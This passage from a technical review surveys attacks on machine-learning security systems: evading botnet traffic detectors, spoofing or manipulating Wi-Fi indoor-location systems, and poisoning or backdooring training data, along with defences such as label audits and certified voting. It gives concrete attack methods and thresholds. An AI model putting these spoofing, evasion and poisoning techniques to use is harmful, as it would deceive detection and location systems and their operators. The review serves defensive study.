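| XGBoost | 69% | 53% | 69% | 63% |

A random forest was the best substitute against all four detectors, including the three that were not random forests, so the attacker did not need to guess the detector's type.

Gradient attacks on neural networks transferred less reliably. In their 2021 study, Nowroozi and colleagues trained convolutional networks on N-BaIoT and two other datasets and attacked them with five methods. Most of the altered examples failed against a different network. In the exceptional cases, which included pairs of networks with different designs but the same training data, 63% to 100% of the examples succeeded.

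The direction in which each attack changes the traffic probably explains much of the difference. A gradient attack may stop just past one neural network's decision boundary, as DeepFool did in the attacks on theft detectors, whereas D2TC moves samples towards average benign traffic, which most detectors trained on similar data should classify as benign.

With the smallest limit on changes, the altered examples in Raj and colleagues' test left the random forest 26.8% accurate and the network they were made for 95.5% accurate. This is unusual, because altered examples normally do the most harm to the model they were made for. The forest was probably sensitive to small changes in general, rather than to something it shared with the network.

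### When both sides adapt

An operator who notices an evasion attack can add the altered traffic to the training data, and the attacker can then look for new changes. Novo simulated five rounds of this contest, using the attack that is allowed to change all 86 features. In one version, the defender retrained on the original data plus the altered records from only the latest round, and in another, the defender kept the altered records from every round. The table shows how much of each new attack got past the detector in use at that point.

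| Attack | Defender keeps the latest round | Defender keeps every round |
|---|---|---|
| First | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Second | 90.2% | 99.5% |
| Third | 59.7% | 14.3% |
| Fourth | 8.9% | 0.5% |
| Fifth | 32.9% | 3.0% |

Keeping the data from every round worked better, but the training set grew each time. The defender who kept only the latest round became vulnerable to old attacks again, and after five rounds its detector missed 55.3% of the records from the second attack. An attacker who does not know how often the defender has retrained may therefore do better with an old attack than with the newest one.

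The low figures in the last rounds may overstate the defender's success. The attack takes only one step along the gradient, and a search with more steps might still succeed.

Retraining on changes that malware cannot make may also leave the detector vulnerable to changes that malware can make. After one round of retraining on the attack that alters all features, Novo's detector missed 0.1% of records altered that way. But it missed 97.6% of connections changed only by making them 100 times as long, up from 91.9% before retraining.

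Schroeder de Witt, Torr and colleagues (2021), in *Fixed Points in Cyber Space*, studied the contest between attacker and detector as a game. Their data came from Locked Shields, a yearly exercise in Estonia in which one team tries to build a botnet inside another team's network. They found that retraining the detector once largely stopped an existing attack that could make five small changes to a record. If the attacker had to keep changes small, the contest could end after that retraining because no attack would be worth making.

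They doubt that attackers are limited to small changes. Most studies look for the smallest change that fools the detector, as if larger changes were harder for the attacker. But command traffic needs little bandwidth, and an operator can compress it, encrypt it or switch to one of many freely available protocols. After defenders retrain the detector, the attacker can make larger changes. This argument applies best to messages between malware and its server. Attackers have less freedom to change a flood or a scan because the traffic itself is the attack.

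Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call the contest between a botnet's attacker and a network's operator a general-sum game, in which one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. Both sides want the network to keep running, since the botnet is useless if the operator shuts the network down. The operator might therefore tolerate a quiet infection, and the attacker might limit the botnet's activity to avoid a drastic response.

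In one simulation, an attacking program and a defending program trained against each other. The attacker soon learned to fool the defender almost every time, then suddenly stopped succeeding at all. The defender ended with a score of about 0.4. About 60% of its inputs should have been malicious, so it could have scored about 0.6 by always raising an alarm. The simulation shows that training both sides at once can be unstable, but it does not show where a real contest would end.

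The attacking program also received an answer after every attempt. In a related test, it needed a million training steps to learn to fool a fixed detector 97% of the time. A botnet operator could hardly collect that many answers without being noticed.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest, as a possible end point, a network that blocks all traffic outside narrow ranges of flow features and changes those ranges over time. A botnet would then have to predict the permitted ranges and imitate them. Such rules might suit a light bulb that sends the same few messages every day, but they would often block a laptop's normal traffic. Normal traffic also changes even without an attacker. A classifier trained on the 2017 exercise had a false-alarm rate of about 3% on that year's traffic and 6% on the next year's.

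### What botnet operators do

Outside the laboratory, the best-documented forms of evasion are much simpler than these attacks. Operators change the addresses and certificates of their control servers when these appear on blocklists. Some malware generates long lists of domain names, so infected devices can find their server even after defenders have blocked some of the names. One dataset used by Nowroozi and colleagues contains such names from more than 25 malware families. Neither method of evasion changes the duration of a connection or the size of its packets.

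In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue more broadly that people who attack machine-learning systems mostly use simple tactics, and that security companies have given defences against gradient attacks a low priority for that reason. Their case studies include phishing pages that got past a commercial detector, so their evidence about botnets is indirect.

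The record-breaking botnets of 2025 did little to hide their floods. Microsoft (2025) reported that in October the Aisuru botnet, made up largely of hijacked home routers and cameras, sent 15.72 terabits per second to a single address in Australia. The traffic came from more than 500,000 addresses. Few of the devices disguised their source addresses, which made them easier to trace, but the botnet was so large that its operator could lose some devices without much effect.

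The Chinese security laboratory XLab reported in December 2025 that somebody had taken down the control domains of Kimwolf, a botnet of about 1.8 million devices, mainly Android TV boxes, at least three times that month. To keep control of the botnet, its operators responded by publishing their server's location through a naming system on the Ethereum blockchain, which no domain registrar can switch off.

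There are no known cases of botnet operators tuning their traffic to fool a classifier, but as with electricity theft, that is only weak evidence that it never happens. Most of the infected devices are in homes, where hardly anyone runs a detector that measures flow features, so operators have little reason to try. Operators of malware that infects company networks, such as TrickBot, have a stronger incentive, and they could begin by keeping connections open longer.

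## Attacks on indoor-location systems

An indoor-location system relies on radio signals, which anyone with a transmitter nearby can alter. The attacker may own one of the access points, carry the device being located, or just be in the same building. Researchers have shifted a device's estimated position by a metre or two by slightly altering Wi-Fi signals, and have moved it to another continent by imitating access points from that continent.

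### How fingerprinting works

A fingerprinting system compares a device's measurements with those from an earlier survey, which usually contains several fingerprints for each reference point. The system may need only some of the access points. For example, Shifat and colleagues started with 620 and kept the 40 that passed a correlation test.

The simplest measurement is received signal strength, one number per access point. Its unit is dBm, a logarithmic scale on which 0 dBm is one milliwatt and each drop of 10 dB divides the power by ten. A reading of −40 dBm is therefore a ten-thousandth of a milliwatt.

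Channel state information (CSI) is more detailed. Wi-Fi splits a channel into dozens of narrow frequencies called subcarriers and sends a known training signal on each. If the transmitter sends s and the receiver measures y, the receiver estimates the channel as

h = y/s.

Reflections from walls and furniture affect each subcarrier differently, so the pattern across subcarriers depends on where the device is. An access point with two antennas and 56 subcarriers gets 112 values from one transmission.

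Systems also differ in which device measures the signal. If a phone measures signals from access points, the obvious threat is a rogue access point, but if an access point measures the phone's signal, the attacker may be the phone's owner.

An indoor-location model can classify a location as one of a set of reference points or use regression to predict its coordinates directly. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-based Floor Classification and Indoor Localization* (Patil, Wang and colleagues, 2021) recommends classification for small areas and regression for large ones.

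### One access point can be enough

Suppose a survey has two reference points and three access points. Reference point A has the fingerprint (−40, −60, −70) dBm and B has (−60, −45, −70) dBm. The system chooses the reference point whose fingerprint has the smaller Euclidean distance to the device's reading. The table shows which point it chooses for a device at A when the first access point's signal weakens.

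| First reading | Distance to A | Distance to B | Estimated position |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | 0 | 25 | A |
| −50 | 10 | 18.0 | A |
| −55.6 | 15.6 | 15.6 | Tie |
| −60 | 20 | 15 | B |

An attacker who controls only the first access point can therefore make the system place the device at B by weakening that access point's signal by slightly more than 15.6 dB, to about 1/37 of its original power.

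In general, if D is the distance between the two fingerprints and the attacker controls access point j, the reading has to move towards B's value, and if necessary past it, by more than

D² / (2·|aⱼ − bⱼ|),

where aⱼ and bⱼ are the readings at A and B. Here D² is 625, so the first access point needs a change of 625/40, or 15.6 dB. The second would have to become 20.8 dB stronger. The third is useless to the attacker, because its reading is the same at both positions. Someone who controlled the first two could weaken one by 10 dB and strengthen the other by 7.5 dB to reach the tie.

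More access points make this harder. If the readings from 20 others each differed by 10 dB between A and B, D² would be 2,625 and the first reading would have to fall by 65.6 dB, to −105.6 dBm. That is below the usual minimum of −100 dBm, so weakening the signal would not be enough.

Switching off an access point might be enough to mislead an indoor-location system. Shifat and colleagues use a scale on which "no signal" is 0 and the weakest signal is 0.25, a gap equivalent to 33 dB. A nearest-neighbour system using that scale would treat the missing signal as a fall of 93 dB and place the device at B. The classifier Shifat and colleagues use is based on decision trees, which are less sensitive to the size of the gap. Voting among separate groups of access points would limit the influence of any one access point, as it does for other corrupted features.

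### What an attacker can do with a transmitter

| Action | Effect on a phone's fingerprint | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken or strengthen one's own access point | One reading changes | Every device in range sees the change |
| Imitate another access point | A distant access point seems to be nearby | Genuine signals may contradict it |
| Jam genuine access points | Their readings disappear | Jamming can also interrupt the phone's connection |
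| Add an unknown access point | None until the operator updates the survey | It has no place in the old fingerprints |

The effect of weakening an access point's signal on a device's estimated location depends on where the device is. A device at A may appear to be at B, while the estimate for a device elsewhere doesn't change. An attacker who wants a particular result therefore has to know both the signal fingerprints and the target's location.

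A location service's answers can reveal the fingerprints in its database. *A Survey and Future Outlook on Indoor Location Fingerprinting Privacy Preservation* (2024) describes attackers who rebuild the database by querying positions on a grid, or who submit artificial fingerprints that are all zeros or all zeros except for a single 1. If a service returned squared distances, an attacker could calculate a reading from two such queries. In the example above, the squared distance from A is 10,100 for (0, 0, 0) and 10,181 for (1, 0, 0), so A's first reading is (10,100 − 10,181 + 1) / 2 = −40.

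Shifat and colleagues simulated access points that disappear, give random readings, or add a fixed or random offset to the true reading. Location errors rose markedly in all four cases when half of the 40 access points were affected. The simulation did not test changes designed to produce a chosen position, so it is closer to equipment failure than to a skilled attack, which might need far fewer access points.

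### Editing the fingerprint directly

Patil and colleagues directly changed the input readings of two neural networks, without transmitting anything. One network identified the floor and the other estimated coordinates. They used UJIIndoorLoc, a public dataset that covers 520 access points and 13 floors in three buildings. The white-box attacks were the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent, and a variant with momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier steps. The table gives results on test data for a change of at most 0.02 to each scaled reading.

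| Attack | Floors identified correctly | Mean location error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 11.8 m |
| Fast gradient sign | 5.9% | 170 m |
| Momentum | 6.7% | 205 m |

Projected gradient descent caused a mean error of 208 m. Guessing among 13 equally common floors would be right 7.7% of the time, so the attacks did more than remove the information in the signals. An error of 170 m could easily put someone in the wrong building.

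The limit of 0.02 applies to each of the 520 readings, so small changes can add up. Patil and colleagues do not give their exact scaling, but if 0 to 1 covered the 109 dB between "no signal" and the strongest reading, each reading could change by about 2.2 dB. Changing all 520 by that amount would move the fingerprint a Euclidean distance of about 50 dB, twice the distance between A and B in the example.

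Such a change would be difficult to produce by radio. A phone in one building is unlikely to detect most access points in the other two, yet the attack can add faint signals from them to the phone's readings. A rogue transmitter would have to imitate hundreds of these access points at precise signal strengths. Someone who controlled the phone's software could edit the readings directly, but could usually report a false position instead.

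Without an attack, the floor classifier was right 98% of the time on validation data and 81% of the time on test data collected four months later. Part of a location system's error therefore comes from age and changed conditions, and an operator could mistake the effects of a mild attack for this ordinary error.

### Sending the attack over the air

The FooLoc attack, described in *Over-The-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Wi-Fi Fingerprinting* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2023), uses signal changes that a real transmitter can make. Its target is an access point that locates devices from the channel state information (CSI) of their transmissions. The attacker controls one of those devices and may want it to appear inside a permitted area when it is outside.

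The attacker multiplies the training signal on subcarrier k by a weight γₖ. The access point still divides by the standard signal sₖ, so it estimates

γₖ·hₖ

instead of the true channel hₖ. The attacker applies the same weights to the message that follows. When the access point corrects the message for the estimated channel, the weights cancel out and the message arrives intact.

This gives the attacker less freedom than editing the feature values directly. All the access point's antennas receive the same transmission, so the weight on a subcarrier applies to every antenna. If two antennas would measure 10 and 4 on a subcarrier, a weight of 1.1 changes the values to 11 and 4.4, and no weight can raise one and lower the other. With two antennas and 56 subcarriers, the attacker has 56 weights to control 112 features.

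The attacker also cannot see what the access point measures. But signals travel along similar paths in both directions, so the attacker can choose the weights by measuring the access point's broadcasts. Each weight must stay between 0.85 and 1.15 and should not differ much from its neighbours, so that the altered signal looks ordinary.

Xiao and colleagues tested two networks in a 12-by-18-metre meeting room. They trained the networks on recordings from 40 spots and attacked from 40 other spots nearby. For this test, they applied the weights to recorded measurements.

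| Result | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Median error without an attack | 0.60 m | 0.54 m |
| Median error when the attacker wants any wrong position | 3.30 m | 3.45 m |
| Median error when the attacker wants a chosen position | 1.48 m | 1.28 m |
| Estimates within 0.75 m of the chosen position | 74.1% | 71.8% |

The researchers then transmitted the altered signals between two research radios in a corridor. The estimated position fell within 0.3 m of a chosen spot 1.8 m away in 65.7% of cases for one network and 77.5% for the other. When the attack only had to produce a sufficiently wrong position, it succeeded more than 99% of the time.

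The alteration was about 18 dB weaker than the signal, or roughly an eighth of its amplitude. The 18 dB figure measures the alteration, not the device's transmission power.

A shift of one or two metres can get a device across the border of a permitted area, but not from the car park to the top floor. The corridor's ten training spots were only 0.6 m apart, so the live test covered a small space. The attacker also knew the network's structure and parameters. The attack was less effective against an unknown network in a test on recorded data. It still beat random weights on one network, but on the other, random changes up to three times as large did about as well.

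*Attacking and Defending Deep-Learning-Based Off-Device Wireless Positioning Systems* (2022) altered transmitted signals in an indoor Wi-Fi scenario and found that knowledge of the model made little difference. Random alterations produced a mean error of more than 63 cm, and full knowledge of the system added only 5 to 6 cm. Random changes may be enough for an attacker who wants to hide rather than appear somewhere specific.

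### More recent work on radio sensing

Xiao and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for adding arbitrary numbers to CSI. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) defends that approach for testing, because multiplying a measurement x by α is the same as adding

δ = (α − 1)·x.

In the example with two antennas, a weight of 1.1 adds 1 to one antenna's value and 0.4 to the other's. Large enough additive attacks include all multiplicative ones, so a system that withstands them is safe from both. But they also include adding 1 to one antenna's value and subtracting 0.4 from the other's, which the FooLoc attacker cannot do. The success of an additive attack may therefore overstate the danger from a real transmitter.

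A device other than the one being located can carry out the attack. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey, describes a hardware platform named RAFA that injects interference into the wireless channel. RAFA uses universal perturbations, which work on many inputs without being recalculated for each one. According to the survey, it significantly increased location errors in both white-box and black-box tests.

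Timing is a further obstacle for a live attack, because a transmitter has to send its altered signal while the person is still moving. *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (2026) proposes GRAW, an attack on classifiers that recognise what a person is doing from CSI. Some of the digital attacks used for comparison need the full recording of an activity before they can calculate a change. GRAW generates changes from recent measurements, without knowing the classifier or how long the activity will last. The paper deals with activities, not positions, but a live attack on a system that locates a moving person would face the same timing problem.

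As its title suggests, that attack is meant to protect people from being sensed. People may manipulate the features a location system uses for the same reason, for instance when employees do not want their employer to track them through the building.

### A wrong position is a wrong label

Surveys are expensive to repeat, so some operators ask users to contribute fingerprints. A contributor who stands at one location but reports another supplies genuine measurements with a false label.

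Nearest-neighbour matching can be very sensitive to a single false record. Suppose the survey holds one fingerprint for A, (−40, −60, −70), and one for B, and an attacker adds (−41, −60, −70) with the label B. The border between the two labels is now at −40.5 on the first reading. If random fluctuations raise and lower readings equally often, the system will place nearly half of the devices at A in position B. If the system instead took a majority vote among the five nearest records, the attacker would need at least three false records nearby.

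In regression, unlike in classification, the effect of false labels depends on how wrong they are as well as how many there are. Suppose nine people correctly label similar fingerprints with one position and a tenth labels one with a position 100 m away. A majority vote ignores the tenth label, but a model trained to minimise squared error, such as Patil and colleagues' coordinate network, tends towards the average of the labels, which is 10 m from the correct position.

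Without a trusted survey, the operator may have nothing to compare a contribution with. *Detecting Location Fraud in Indoor Mobile Crowdsensing* (2017) considers services that pay or ask people to report data from a given place, such as the temperature. Its method collects Wi-Fi and magnetic fingerprints with the reports to check where people were, without a prior record of each place's true fingerprint. If most reports from a rarely visited room are false, the honest ones look like the outliers.

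In federated learning, the operator cannot see the fingerprints. *Federated Learning for Localization* (2020) simulated users who each trained a model on 500 of their own fingerprints. A user who relabelled all 500 would send a model in the same format as everyone else's. Phones also measure the same signal differently, which can make honest updates look suspicious. *SAFELOC* (Singampalli, Gufran and Pasricha, 2024) addresses these differences and poisoning together.

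Poisoning can also create a backdoor, so that a signal containing the attacker's trigger produces a wrong position. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Massive MIMO Localization*, by Zhao, Wang and Mao, examines such attacks on location systems that use base stations with many antennas.

### Spoofing public Wi-Fi positioning

Public positioning services locate phones using wireless access points that the services do not own. Apple's iPhone and iPod touch used one such service, run by Skyhook. In 2009, *Attacks on public WLAN-based positioning systems*, by Tippenhauer, Rasmussen and colleagues, showed that an attacker could control the computed location. The accompanying technical report, *iPhone and iPod Location Spoofing*, describes the experiments in detail.

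Skyhook located phones using a database of access-point positions rather than by matching full fingerprints. The database identified each access point by its MAC address, a hardware number that the access point broadcasts and any other transmitter can copy. A phone sent Skyhook the addresses it detected, received the access points' positions and used them to calculate its own.

The researchers imitated four access points in New York, near devices that were in Europe.

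| Situation | Position shown |
|---|---|
| iPod with no genuine access points in range | New York |
| iPod with genuine access points in range | None, because the signals contradicted one another |
| iPod with the genuine access points jammed | New York |
| iPhone, which also used mobile-phone masts | The rough position from the masts, in Europe |

Tippenhauer and colleagues could still shift the iPhone's reported position by about 1 km, which was within the margin of error of the position estimated from the masts. The masts limited the attack because they provided separate, though less precise, evidence of location. An attacker who also jammed or imitated the masts might have avoided this limit, but the researchers did not try this.

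The experiments also corrupted Skyhook's database, because the service updated it from users' queries. While false signals placed the iPod in the city centre, the iPod also reported the real access point at the university that it was using for internet access. Skyhook had no record of that access point and added it at the false position, about 1 km from its real location.

The researchers then ran a second access point with the same address at the university for several days. Phones requesting their position there reported the address to Skyhook, which eventually changed the access point's recorded position to the university. The new position was correct in this case, but the same method could make Skyhook record a false one.

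None of the people whose phones supplied these reports had lied. Skyhook seemed to accept whichever position most reports supported, so the attack needed more queries at the new place than at the old one. An attacker therefore needs a majority of the reports for only one access point, not for the whole database, much like the intruder who flipped 101 labels in a single region. An access point in a quiet street would be easier to move than one in a railway station, because fewer phones report it.

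### Newer attacks and reported misuse

In *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services*, Liu and Papadimitratos (2025) showed that similar attacks still worked. They jammed satellite signals and imitated Wi-Fi access points, using equipment that cost less than $50. Popular phone applications then relied on the false Wi-Fi signals and followed a route the attackers had chosen. The applications often did not tell users that satellite positioning had failed.

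In a more expensive attack, Liu and Papadimitratos sent false satellite signals instead. Google Maps showed a position close to the false one even when Wi-Fi and other networks indicated a different location. Such a mismatch had stopped the attack on the iPhone in the earlier experiment. They warn that if the phone shares its data, the provider may label nearby access points with the false position, but they did not demonstrate this.

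There are also reports of people using false positions in practice. Ride-hailing companies have assigned passengers to "ghost drivers", who can fake their positions to make it look as if they picked someone up and completed the trip. Pokémon GO players have faked their positions to collect rewards, and false positions can make rental scooters appear to be inside their permitted area.

These cases involve outdoor services, and the person who benefits often owns the phone. Android has a developer setting that replaces the phone's position with any other, so the owner does not need to imitate an access point or know anything about a classifier. Liu and Papadimitratos describe the setting as a legal and easy way to simulate a false location. Radio attacks are more useful against somebody else's phone, or against a building system that measures the signals itself.

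## Defences that protect training

An operator can protect training by removing suspicious examples or by limiting how much any one example or device can influence the classifier. Some defences that limit influence come with a proof that holds regardless of what the attacker knows. Confidence in the other defences depends largely on whether anyone has tested them against an attacker who knew how they worked.

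### Removing outliers

A common defence is to remove unusual examples before training. A filter scores how unusual each example is and discards the highest-scoring ones in each class, for instance the top 5%. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) studied five such filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*.

| Filter | An example looks suspicious if |
|---|---|
| Distance | It lies far from the average of its class |
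| Slab | It lies far from that average along the line that joins the two class averages |
| Loss | A classifier trained on all the data fits it badly |
| Singular values | It lies outside the few directions in which most of the data vary |
| Nearest neighbours | Its fifth-nearest neighbour is far away |

The filters stopped every earlier attack that Koh and colleagues tried, because the designers of those attacks had not accounted for filters. The team then built attacks to evade the filters, assuming an attacker who knows the clean training data, the test data and the defender's whole procedure. These attacks added false examples equal to 3% of the data and raised a linear support vector machine's error from 3% to 24% on spam e-mails and from 12% to 29% on film reviews.

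These attacks succeed because the attacker can coordinate the false examples. Six identical false records each have five neighbours at distance zero, so the nearest-neighbour filter accepts them wherever they lie. A small cluster hardly moves the class averages that the distance filter uses, so the attacker looks for the most harmful position within that filter's limit. The loss filter relies on a classifier that has already learned from the false examples and may fit them well.

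A stronger penalty on large weights reduces the influence of any single example, but Koh and colleagues found that it can make the classifier more vulnerable. The penalised classifier is less able to fit the few false examples, and an example that a support vector machine has not fitted continues to affect the position of its decision boundary.

### Auditing the labels

Label flipping does not alter the measurements, so a defender has to look for labels that do not match them. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested such audits on FLIP, an existing attack that creates a backdoor with false labels alone. FLIP chooses label changes that steer training much as images with a trigger would. It changed 1,500 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. In one test, the resulting network classified 99.7% of trucks as deer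 when the trigger, a faint wave pattern, covered the image.

The audit turns each image into a feature vector, scores how badly the label fits, and deletes the images with the worst fit before training. Dey and Islam compared two main scores. The neighbour score is the share of an image's nearest neighbours that have a different label. The prototype score measures how much better the image matches the average of another class than the average of the class it is labelled as.

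The choice of features affected detection more than the choice of score. Earlier audits took their features from a network trained on the suspect labels, and such a network has already learned to group mislabelled images with their false class. In a test where the attacker wanted dogs classified as cats, the neighbour score with these features ranked a random false label as more suspicious than a random correct one only 55% of the time, when chance is 50%. With features from DINOv2, a public network trained on unlabelled images, it did so 97% of the time.

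Dey and Islam also retrained the classifier after each audit. The table compares their prototype audit, which used DINOv2, with SPECTRE, an earlier audit that FLIP's designers recommend.

| Backdoor | Audit | Images deleted | Accuracy on normal images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Prototype | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
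| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Prototype | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

The prototype audit made the backdoor much weaker but did not remove it. The baseline for this comparison is a network trained on correct labels, which still mistakes 6.1% of dogs with the wave pattern for cats.

An audit can rank false labels well and still leave a working backdoor in the classifier. On the dog-to-cat attack, Confident Learning, a standard method, ranked labels slightly better than the prototype audit. But when both deleted the same number of images, the backdoor worked 67% of the time after Confident Learning and 26% after the prototype audit. The two results can differ because the ranking measure covers all 50,000 labels, whereas the operator deletes only the few thousand images ranked most suspicious.

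Dey and Islam then gave the attacker the audit's scoring program. When the attacker used only flips that the prototype audit scored as normal, that audit found 1.4% of them, while the neighbour audit found 58.5%. At the same level of caution, the attacker could place 579 flips that passed the prototype audit, but only five that passed the neighbour audit.

Making the label flips inconspicuous also weakened the attack. The paper's figures imply that the resulting backdoors worked less than 30% of the time even without an audit, and deleting 5% of the data lowered the success rate by another four or five percentage points. This attacker did not redesign the whole attack around the audit, so a stronger one might do better.

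The method may work less well on sensor data. DINOv2 had already learned from images much like those in CIFAR-10, and Dey and Islam did not test the method on unfamiliar data. A utility could train a similar network on its own unlabelled readings, but the neighbour audit would still be risky for rare classes. A genuine theft that resembles honest use has mostly honest neighbours, so the audit would delete it. If an intruder has flipped 101 of the 200 thefts in one region, as in the earlier example, the 99 correct labels look about as suspicious as the false ones.

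### Training that expects false labels

An operator can also keep all the data and choose a training method that accounts for false labels, as the majority constraint does. In 2025, Melis Ilayda Bal, Volkan Cevher and Michael Muehlebach proposed a form of adversarial training in which the classifier learns from examples whose labels have been changed as an attacker might change them.

In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) object that such defences often rely on rules of thumb and have failed against attackers who adapted to them. However, the failures they cite concern outlier filters and defences against evasion, and so provide only indirect evidence about adversarial training on labels.

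Another method, which Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues published in 2020, in effect trains many classifiers on copies of the data with randomly flipped labels and uses their consensus as the prediction. A few more flips by an attacker then have a limited effect, and the method can calculate a number of flips that are certain not to change each prediction. For linear classifiers, it can calculate the consensus without training the many classifiers.

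The added noise reduces accuracy. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) reports that the noise-based method was less than 60% accurate on handwritten digits. For most test images, it could not guarantee the right answer if even 200 of the 60,000 labels were flipped.

### Certified voting

Levine and Feizi's certified defence uses each training label in only one model. For example, an operator could sort the training records by their measurements alone, deal them out in turn into 101 parts and train one model on each part. The models vote on every new input. Because the sorting ignores labels, a record stays in the same part if its label is flipped, and the flip affects only one model. As in the vote among groups of features, one changed vote reduces the winning class's lead by at most two.

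If the vote is 70 to 31, the lead is 39. After any 19 flips, the result is still at least 51 to 50, but a 20th could reverse it. In general, if the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the prediction survives any

⌊(n₁ − n₂)/2⌋

flips, where the brackets mean rounding down. When the lead is even and the rule for breaking ties favours the runner-up, the number is one lower.

The proof holds against an attacker who knows the models, the split and the input. It requires training to produce the same model whenever the data are the same, so the operator has to fix the order of the examples and any random choices. The training data need not be clean. If at most 19 of the operator's labels are false, correct labels would have led to the same prediction, though that prediction may still be wrong.

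An attacker who can replace whole records has more influence. A new record could shift the sorted order and change many parts at once, so for this case Levine and Feizi assign each record to a part by a fixed calculation on its contents. A replacement may then remove a record from one part and add a false one to another, which can change two votes, so a lead of 39 votes survives nine replacements.

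The main drawback is that each model learns from few labels. The table shows results for label flips on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the number of flips at which half of the test images were still certain to receive the right label.

| Models | Labels per model | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Flips withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 200 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
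| 1,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

Accuracy falls so little because the models can share the images when only the labels may be false. A network can first learn useful features from all 50,000 images without their labels, and each model then needs labels only for the final step. If the images may be false too, each model has to learn everything from its own part of the training data. In that case, the vote of 50 models was 70.2% accurate, and the predictions for half of the test images withstood the addition or removal of nine training images. With 1,000 models, accuracy fell to 44.5%.

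Dividing the training data among many models and taking a vote would be difficult for a utility with records like those of Coma-Puig and Carmona, about 310,000 cases of which 3.4% were losses. With 101 models, even a unanimous vote would withstand only 50 flipped labels, or 0.016% of the total. To withstand flips of 1%, the utility would need more than 6,200 models, each trained on about 50 cases with only one or two losses. Many of those models might never raise an alarm. If the vote missed a loss as a result, a certificate would guarantee only that the attacker could not change that wrong answer.

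Other methods may not be able to do much better than voting. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a learner needs n clean examples to classify an input correctly, no defence with N examples can withstand more than roughly N/n poisoned ones. If that is true, voting comes within a constant factor of the limit, provided its models learn from as few examples as possible. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds that voting's guarantee covers backdoors, as long as the trigger does not already fool a classifier trained on clean data.

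### Exact certificates

Certified voting assumes that a single flip can change any model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. An exact certificate gives the largest number of flips that a particular prediction can withstand. In 2025, Mahalakshmi Sabanayagam and colleagues published LabelCert, the first exact certificate for neural networks. Computing it is practical only for a few hundred training examples.

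Mohgaonkar and colleagues extended the method to tens of thousands of examples. Like LabelCert, it uses the fact that an infinitely wide neural network, trained in a certain way, behaves like a support vector machine. That machine gives training example i a weight αᵢ between 0 and a chosen limit C, and classifies an input t by the sign of

α₁y₁Q(t,1) + … + αₘyₘQ(t,m).

Here yᵢ is the label, +1 or −1, and Q(t,i) measures how similar t and example i are according to the network. Normally, one flipped label can change many of the weights, which makes the worst case hard to find. But if C is small enough, every weight equals C whatever the labels are. The classifier then amounts to a vote among the training examples, weighted by their similarity to the input.

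The attacker's best strategy in such a vote is to flip the labels that contribute most to the winning side until the result changes. If the winning side leads by 41 and its largest contributions are 1 each, then, ignoring the constant C, each flip reduces the lead by at most 2, so any 20 flips leave the prediction unchanged.

On CIFAR-10, a single classifier of this kind still had some certified predictions after 1,000 flips (2% of the labels), while Levine and Feizi's vote among 1,000 models had none beyond 500. Voting with exact certificates for each model sometimes gave better results with fewer models. In one CIFAR-10 test, 10 models withstood a median of 219 flips, compared with 173 for 1,000 models.

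The certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. A small C can reduce accuracy, and it limits how closely the classifier fits its data, much like the strong penalty that Koh and colleagues found could backfire. But their attacker could add examples anywhere, while these certificates cover only flipped labels on genuine measurements.

### Combining updates from many devices

In federated learning, the server cannot inspect the training examples, so most defences examine the updates that devices send. The server can replace federated averaging with the median of each parameter, or with a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. If nine devices send the value 1 and a tenth sends 100, the ordinary average is 10.9, but both the median and a mean trimmed by one value at each end are 1.

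Multi-Krum instead selects whole updates that lie close to others, and requires an assumption about the number of attackers. In FLTrust, the server trains on its own small, clean dataset and gives more weight to updates that point in a similar direction to the server's update.

These methods treat unusual updates as suspicious, but honest devices can have unusual data. Suppose only three of 100 homes have an infected camera, and only their updates raise a parameter that helps to recognise the camera's traffic. An ordinary average keeps 3% of the change. The median removes it, and distance-based selection may reject all three homes. Reference data help only if they include similar traffic. *Precision Guided Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kumar, Mohan and Machiry, 2024) notes that FLTrust performs worse when its reference data differ greatly from the devices'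 data.

FedZZ, a defence by Kumar and colleagues, compares each device's update with the combined update of a group that does not include that device. With half of the devices malicious, it kept an accuracy of 67.4% in an image test, while the next-best method fell to 43.4%. However, its reported false-positive rate is up to 45%, compared with 80% for existing methods, so a server could discard nearly half of the honest updates.

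An attacker who knows what the server compares can shape an update to pass its checks. In *Poisoning with A Pill*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) confined the harmful changes to a small part of the network and kept the whole update close to what an honest device might send. The attack more than doubled error rates on average, and raised them up to sevenfold, across defences that included the median, the trimmed mean, Multi-Krum and FLTrust. The attacker in this case writes the update directly instead of flipping labels.

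### AntiFLipper

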